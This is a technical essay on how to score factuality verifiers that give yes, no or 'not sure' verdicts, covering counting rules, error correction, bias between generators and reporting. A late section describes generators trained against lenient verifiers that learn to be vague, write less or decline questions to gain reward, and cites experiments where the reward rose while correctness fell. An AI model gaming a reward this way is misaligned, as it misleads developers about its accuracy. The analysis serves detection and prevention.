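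Kalai and colleagues say it may be better to withhold low-confidence answers from users who disregard warnings. For a verifier, that could mean removing the doubtful statement from the text. If the developer shows the statement anyway, the label should give the reason for doubt, because "no source mentions this prize" is more informative than "not sure" and harder to mistake for approval.

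## Counting "not sure" verdicts in a factuality score

Once the verifier has judged every statement, a program turns the verdicts into a score for the text. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, but a "not sure" has no obvious value. This value is separate from the credit the verifier gets for answering "not sure". In the earlier example of 1,000 statements, the choice of value alone changes the text's score by 14 points.

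### Where the value of one half comes from

A "not sure" verdict is often counted as one half. An early example is *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), a method for spotting invented facts without an outside source. It samples several more answers to the same request and checks whether they agree with each sentence of the original. In one version, GPT-3 checks whether each sampled answer supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's inconsistency score. GPT-3 replied yes or no 98% of the time, so counting the other replies as 0 or 1 would have changed the scores by only 0.01 on average.

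Another version in the same paper uses a classifier whose three classes are support, contradiction and neutral. The score ignores the neutral class and rescales the other two to sum to 1. If the classifier gives support 2%, neutral 95% and contradiction 3%, the sentence gets a contradiction score of 0.6, although support and contradiction together had only 5% of the probability.

Chen and Mueller's *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness* (2023) presents BSDetector, a method that asks a model whether its own answer is correct and counts "correct" as 1, "incorrect" as 0 and "I am not sure" as 0.5. Chen and Mueller offered three options because models that rated their confidence from 0 to 100 tended to say more than 90. The average value of the model's replies makes up 30% of BSDetector's confidence score, and agreement among repeated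 answers makes up the rest. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, used the same three values in UQLM, a Python toolkit.

BSDetector and UQLM use these values to rank answers from most to least trustworthy. For a single verdict, any value between 0 and 1 for "not sure" produces the same ranking, so one half works as well as any other. The exact value matters when a program averages the verdicts and reports the average as the share of true statements.

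### The best single value

Squared error is smallest when the value given to "not sure" equals the share of "not sure" statements that are true. A value of 0.5 is therefore best only if half of those statements are true. In the 1,000-statement example, 80 of the 140 "not sure" statements are true, so the best value is 0.57.

*FactBench* (2024) used a verifier that labels statements "supported", "unsupported" or "undecidable". Two annotators checked 570 undecidable statements from four models' responses and found 57% of them factual. The paper used this result to justify giving undecidable statements a weight of 0.5.

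The share of undecided statements that were true differed between generators, however, from 51% for Llama 3.1 405B to 68% for GPT-4o. If a fifth of each model's statements were undecided, counting each as half a true statement would understate GPT-4o's score by 3.7 points and Llama's by 0.2. Using the same value for every generator therefore penalises the one whose undecided statements are more often true.

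Even the best value for "not sure" doesn't make the score correct. In the example, counting each "not sure" as 0.57 gives a score of 82%, although 80% of the statements are true. The 2-point error comes from the decisive verdicts, because the verifier accepted 60 false statements and rejected only 40 true ones.

### Four rules and the range between them

The table applies four rules to the 1,000-statement example, then to a second text in which only 60% of the statements are true. The verifier has the same error rates on both. On the second text it answers yes 630 times, "not sure" 180 times and no 190 times.

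| Treatment of "not sure" | Score when 80% are true | Score when 60% are true |
|---|---|---|
| Count as false | 74% | 63% |
| Count as half | 81% | 72% |
| Leave out | 86% | 77% |
| Count as true | 88% | 81% |

Counting each "not sure" verdict as one half gives the score closest to the correct one on the first text, but only because the verifier's errors nearly cancel out there. On the second text, this method's score is 12 points too high, and counting "not sure" as false comes closest.

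If the decisive verdicts are right, the true figure lies between 74% and 88%, however many of the 140 undecided statements are true. Mistakes in the decisive verdicts can put the true figure outside the range, as in the second text, where the range is 63% to 81% and the true figure is 60%. The range also leaves out the chance involved in which statements the developer tested, so it isn't a confidence interval. Its width equals the share of "not sure" verdicts and shows how much the choice of rule can change the score.

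The choice of rule sometimes matters very little. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports 85,022 claims, of which 77,293 were supported, 5,540 hallucinated and 2,189 unverifiable. The four rules give scores from 90.9% to 93.5%. In Niwa and colleagues' Japanese sample, annotators could not decide on 559 of 1,738 checkable claims, and the scores would range from 53% to 86%.

Counting "not sure" as false works for a score that measures how much of a text a reader can rely on without further checking, or how much of it a named source supports. FActScore does this, as do both scores in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), which treats a claim without support from a trustworthy source as one type of hallucination. The drawback is that true statements about poorly documented subjects lower the score.

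Counting "not sure" as true suits a search for outright errors. Valjakka and colleagues tested one labelling instruction that does this, under which a claim that the reference answer doesn't mention is a hallucination only if some specific detail in it is false. A developer who uses this rule should call the result the share of statements with no detected error, since nobody has shown that the "not sure" statements are true.

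Leaving out "not sure" statements is safe only when the verdict is missing for a reason unrelated to whether the statement is true, such as a search service that failed for an hour. Chen and Mueller suggest omitting the least confident evaluations when no people are available to check them, but those are unlikely to be a random sample. Counting each "not sure" verdict as one half is reasonable when a hand check of some of these statements finds about half of them true, though the developer could then use the measured share instead.

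### How leaving statements out favours some generators

Verifiers tend to return "not sure" on hard statements, which generators also tend to get wrong. In the 1,000-statement example, leaving out the "not sure" verdicts removes 140 statements, of which 57% are true, and keeps 860, of which 84% are true. The score would therefore be about 4 points too high even if every decisive verdict were right.

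This bias can also change which generator looks better. Suppose two generators each write 700 easy statements, 90% of them true, and 300 hard ones, half of them true. Overall, 78% of each generator's statements are true. The first generator gives names and dates, so the verifier can settle every statement. The second words its hard statements so vaguely that the verifier answers "not sure" to all 300. If all the verifier's "true" and "false" verdicts are correct, the first generator scores 78% under every rule. The second scores 90% when the program leaves out "not sure" verdicts, 63% when it counts them as false and 93% when it counts them as true.

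On the hardest requests in *FactBench*, Llama 3.1 405B scored 68.6% and the smaller 70B version scored 70.1%, with undecidable statements counted as unsupported. Counting them as true would have put the larger model ahead, because it had fewer unsupported statements. It also had the most undecidable statements of any model compared, because it used more words like "solid" and "well-known", and the verifier usually called statements with such words undecidable.

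The same problem arises when a score leaves out whole responses. FactBench's precision score averages only over the requests that a model answered, and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined almost 10% of the hardest ones. If it would have answered those requests badly, declining them raised its score.

### Correcting the score for the verifier's mistakes

A developer who knows the verifier's error rates can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If *a* is the share of true statements that receive a yes and *f* is the false acceptance rate, then

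true share = (share of yes verdicts − *f*) / (*a* − *f*).

In the example, *a* is 0.85 and *f* is 0.30, so the result is (0.74 − 0.30) / (0.85 − 0.30) = 80%. The formula reverses the equation that Jain and colleagues used to model judges' errors.

It also shows when an uncorrected score is too high or too low. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its uncorrected score is too high for a generator that gets fewer than 75% of its answers right, and too low for one that gets more than 75% right.

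In simulations with this judge, 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while those around the corrected score did about 95% of the time. The correction also worked on human votes comparing chatbots, but there the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so an unbiased score can still be too imprecise to tell two similar models apart.

The formula extends to three verdicts if the program gives "not sure" a value and uses averages instead of shares:

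true share = (mean score − mean on false statements) / (mean on true statements − mean on false statements).

If "not sure" counts as one half, the true statements in the example average 0.90, the false ones average 0.45, and all 1,000 statements average 0.81. The corrected score is (0.81 − 0.45) / (0.90 − 0.45) = 80%.

Any other value for "not sure" gives the same answer. If the value is *w*, the mean is 0.74 + 0.14*w* overall, 0.85 + 0.10*w* on true statements and 0.30 + 0.30*w* on false ones. The formula becomes

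(0.44 − 0.16*w*) / (0.55 − 0.20*w*),

and the top is always 0.8 times the bottom. The argument about whether "not sure" should count as 0, one half or 1 therefore disappears once the developer corrects the score. The value affects only how precise the result is. The next table shows this for 1,000 new statements from a text that is 80% true, corrected with the 800 true and 200 false statements in the labelled sample. The margins come from Lee and colleagues' variance formula, extended to three verdicts.

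| Value of "not sure" | Mean on true statements | Mean on false statements | Expected corrected score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 80% | ±6.5 points |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 80% | ±6.2 points |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 80% | ±7.8 points |

Counting "not sure" as true gives the widest margin because it brings the averages for true and false statements closest together. Any value from 0.3 to 0.5 does about equally well here.

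This formula does not work if the "not sure" verdicts are left out, because it would then give 84%, which is the share of true statements among only those that received a decisive verdict.

The correction uses labels inefficiently. If people labelled 1,000 statements from the new text directly, the margin would be ±2.5 points, compared with ±6.2 for the corrected score. Even with unlimited verdicts from the verifier, the corrected score's margin would be ±4.1. The labelled sample is therefore worth building only if the developer can use it for several texts.

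Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about current judges. They tested seven on chatbot comparisons, and none was accurate enough for the correction to outperform direct measurement with the same number of labels, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. By their formula, using a judge that is right 90% of the time on both true and false statements outperforms direct labelling only when between 17% and 83% of a text's statements are true. If 95% are true, the judge would have to be right about 96% of the time.

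### Whether the error rates carry over

The correction assumes that the verifier treats true statements the same way in the new text as in the labelled sample, and likewise for false ones. The share of statements that are true can differ between the two. In the second text above, 60% of statements are true, and counting each "not sure" as one half gives a mean score of 0.72. The corrected score is (0.72 − 0.45) / 0.45 = 60%, which matches the true share.

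The share of statements that are true for each verdict changes with the mix of true and false statements, so shares from one text can give the wrong score for another. In the labelled sample, 92% of statements with a yes verdict were true, compared with 57% for "not sure" and 33% for no. On the second text, only 81% of the yes verdicts are correct. Applying the labelled sample's shares to that text's 630 yes, 180 "not sure" and 190 no verdicts gives a score of about 75%, which is 15 points too high.

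Another method, prediction-powered inference, adjusts the new score by the average gap between truth and score in the labelled sample. The sample was 80% true and scored 81%, so the method subtracts one point from the new score of 72% and gives 71%. Lee and colleagues simulated this situation by holding the true value at 50% and varying the labelled sample from 25% to 75% true. Of the five estimators they compared, only the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased.

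The ranking changes when the labelled statements are a random selection from the text being scored. Both other methods are then valid, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. They also describe a version with an adjustable weight *λ*:

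true share = labelled true share + *λ* × (mean score on unlabelled statements − mean score on labelled statements).

Like the value of "not sure" in the corrected score, *λ* changes the precision of the result but not its expected value.

For the verifier in the example, though, the verdicts add little precision. Labels on 1,000 randomly chosen statements give a margin of error of ±2.5 points. Adding verdicts on another 1,000, and counting each verdict as the share of true statements among those that received it, reduces the margin to about ±2.3 points.

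Having three verdicts lets the developer test whether the verifier's error rates carry over to a new text. If they do, the corrected score should be about the same whatever value "not sure" is given. Suppose the new text receives 700 yes verdicts, 220 "not sure" and 80 no. The corrected score is 73% if "not sure" counts as false and 91% if it counts as true. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points, and this one is 18, so the verifier's error rates must be different on this text. A developer who only calculated the score with "not sure" counted as one half would get 80% and miss the discrepancy.

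A corrected score above 100% or below 0% can be another sign. In the example, even a completely true text should receive a yes on only 85% of its statements. If 92% of a long text's statements receive a yes, the formula gives 113%, and the labelled sample probably doesn't represent that text. The rates can pass both checks and still be wrong, because changes in different rates can offset each other.

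### One labelled sample for several generators

The correction needs only the verifier's error rates, but rates measured on one generator may not apply to another. The verifier may miss a larger share of one generator's mistakes than of another's, or accept its own output too readily.

Suppose 80% of each generator's statements are true. The verifier accepts 85% of the true statements from both generators, but it accepts 30% of the first generator's false statements and 50% of the second's. It therefore accepts 74% of the first generator's statements overall and 78% of the second's. Correcting both scores with the first generator's error rates gives 80% and 87%. The correction widens the false difference from 4 points to 7 because it divides by *a* − *f*, which is 0.55.

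*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong. It compares the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate in biology. The table shows the differences estimated from Mistral Large's verdicts.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
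| Rogan–Gladen, one shared labelled sample | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a sample for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered with adjustable weight, a sample for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the raw result worse and produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Using separate samples removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Only the last method got the direction of the difference right, though it overstated the size.

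This happened because *a* − *f*, which measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers but 0.38 for Qwen's. The gap was similar with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B (0.18 and 0.53). That judge might favour a model from its own family, but Mistral Large has no such tie, so favouritism can't fully explain the result.

Fiedler recommends measuring *a* − *f* for each generator before sharing a sample, and treating a clear difference as a warning. A small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in *a* − *f* included zero. But with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero.

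These judges were poor, and they graded exam answers instead of single statements. A verifier that better separates true statements from false ones would amplify the error less. But even a small remaining bias can reverse the ranking of two generators with nearly equal scores, which is the comparison that matters most to developers.

### What a generator gains from statements nobody can check

When developers use the score as a training reward, the rule for counting "not sure" verdicts affects what the generator learns to write. Suppose the first nine statements in a response received eight yes verdicts and one no. For the tenth, the generator can write a specific statement, which has a 60% chance of a yes and otherwise gets a no, or a vague one, which always gets a "not sure".

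| Treatment of "not sure" | Average score with a specific statement | Score with a vague statement |
|---|---|---|
| Count as false | 86% | 80% |
| Count as half | 86% | 85% |
| Leave out | 86% | 89% |
| Count as true | 86% | 90% |

If "not sure" counts as half, a vague statement raises the expected score more than a specific one only when the specific one has less than a 50% chance of a "yes". If the program leaves "not sure" verdicts out, that threshold is 89%, the score of the other nine statements. If they count as true, the vague statement is better whenever a "yes" is not certain.

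Counting "not sure" as false removes the reward for vagueness, but the generator can still raise its score by writing less. Omitting the tenth statement gives 8 out of 9, or 89%, under every rule. A measure that also rewards quantity, such as F1@K, can prevent this. With *K* set to 10, omitting the statement scores 84%, and writing it scores 86% on average. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* sets *K* to the median number of claims across all the models' responses, so one model's score depends partly on how much the others write.

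Valjakka and colleagues tested a labelling instruction under which an answer that is wrong but vague is not a hallucination. This distinction is useful for classifying errors, but it could make a poor reward, because a generator trained to avoid only hallucinations in this sense could score higher by being vague.

The closest experiment is in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, whose reward drops only when the verifier finds a contradiction. The table above suggests that this reward should lead the generator to write more uncheckable statements, but that doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. The share of incorrect claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell from 76.2% to 45.8%. This test counted a claim as correct only if retrieved evidence supported it, so replacing false claims with uncheckable ones would not have lowered the share. The trained model also made nearly as many correct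 claims as before.

The same paper compared this reward with VeriScore, which gives credit for the share of claims that the evidence supports. The VeriScore reward lowered the share of incorrect claims less, to 51.7%. It also reduced the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality, by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the contradiction-based reward. So a stricter counting rule doesn't always make a better reward. But the two rewards also differ in whether they grade the whole response or each claim, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the counting rule.

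Several precautions may have kept the generator from exploiting the lenient rule. The researchers penalised it for drifting from the original model and stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. They also discarded requests for which they had found fewer than three web pages, so the verifier usually had evidence. The drift penalty matters for short questions too, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns the full reward, so without the penalty the generator could have earned the maximum by declining everything. After training, it gave 44% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, partly by declining more often.

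Other experiments, outside fact-checking, show that generators exploit lenient verifiers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used decisions governed by rules written as code, so a program could check exactly whether an explanation gave the real reason for a decision. Compared with training on this exact check, training against one lenient verifier lowered the true reward in every replication, and a second lenient verifier lowered it more. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small model-based verifier for mathematics gave rewards that tracked GPT-4o's grades for about 450 training steps and then diverged from them, so a short trial would have missed the problem.

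Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain why you can't detect this from the reward alone. Suppose the verifier accepts 70% of responses early in training and 10% of the accepted ones are wrong, so 63% of all responses are both accepted and correct. Later it accepts 80%, but 25% of those are wrong. The reward has risen by 10 points, while the share of responses that are both accepted and correct has fallen to 60%.

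They prove that, if the verifier is fixed and never rejects a correct response, the training record looks the same whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. An audit that establishes whether some of the accepted responses are true therefore helps, while better logging does not. In their experiment with a language model, the reward from the verifier rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the decline.

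If a three-verdict verifier gives any reward for "not sure" statements, the audit should include them. The developer should also track the number of "not sure" verdicts. If it rises during training while the number of "no" verdicts falls, the generator may be getting vaguer instead of more accurate.

None of these experiments changed only the value of a "not sure" verdict. Until one does, the safest reward probably gives uncheckable statements no credit and includes a separate term for how much the response covers. This follows from the arithmetic above, but no experiment has confirmed it for fact verification.

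### What a report should state

Fiedler offers a checklist for reporting scores based on a model's verdicts. The version below is adapted to three verdicts and the problems above.

- The numbers of yes, no and "not sure" verdicts, so that readers can apply a different rule. Refusals and unreadable replies from the verifier need their own counts, as do requests that the generator declined.
- The value given to "not sure", and the scores that would result from counting all such verdicts as false and all as true.
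- Whether the score is raw or corrected, and by which method.
- The size and date of the labelled sample, the number of false statements in it, and the generators and topics it came from.
- How often the verifier gave each verdict on true and on false statements, with intervals.
- For a comparison, these rates for each generator separately. If they clearly differ, the report should make a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result.
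- What the confidence interval covers. It may reflect the choice of statements, the size of the labelled sample, variation between runs or all three.
- Whether the same verifier supplied the reward during training, since the generator may have learned to exploit its mistakes.

For the text that is 60% true, such a report could read: "The verifier answered yes to 630 of 1,000 statements, no to 190 and 'not sure' to 180. The raw score is 63% if 'not sure' counts as false and 81% if it counts as true. The corrected score is 60%, with a 95% interval of 52% to 68%. The correction used 1,000 labelled statements written by the same generator, 200 of them false."
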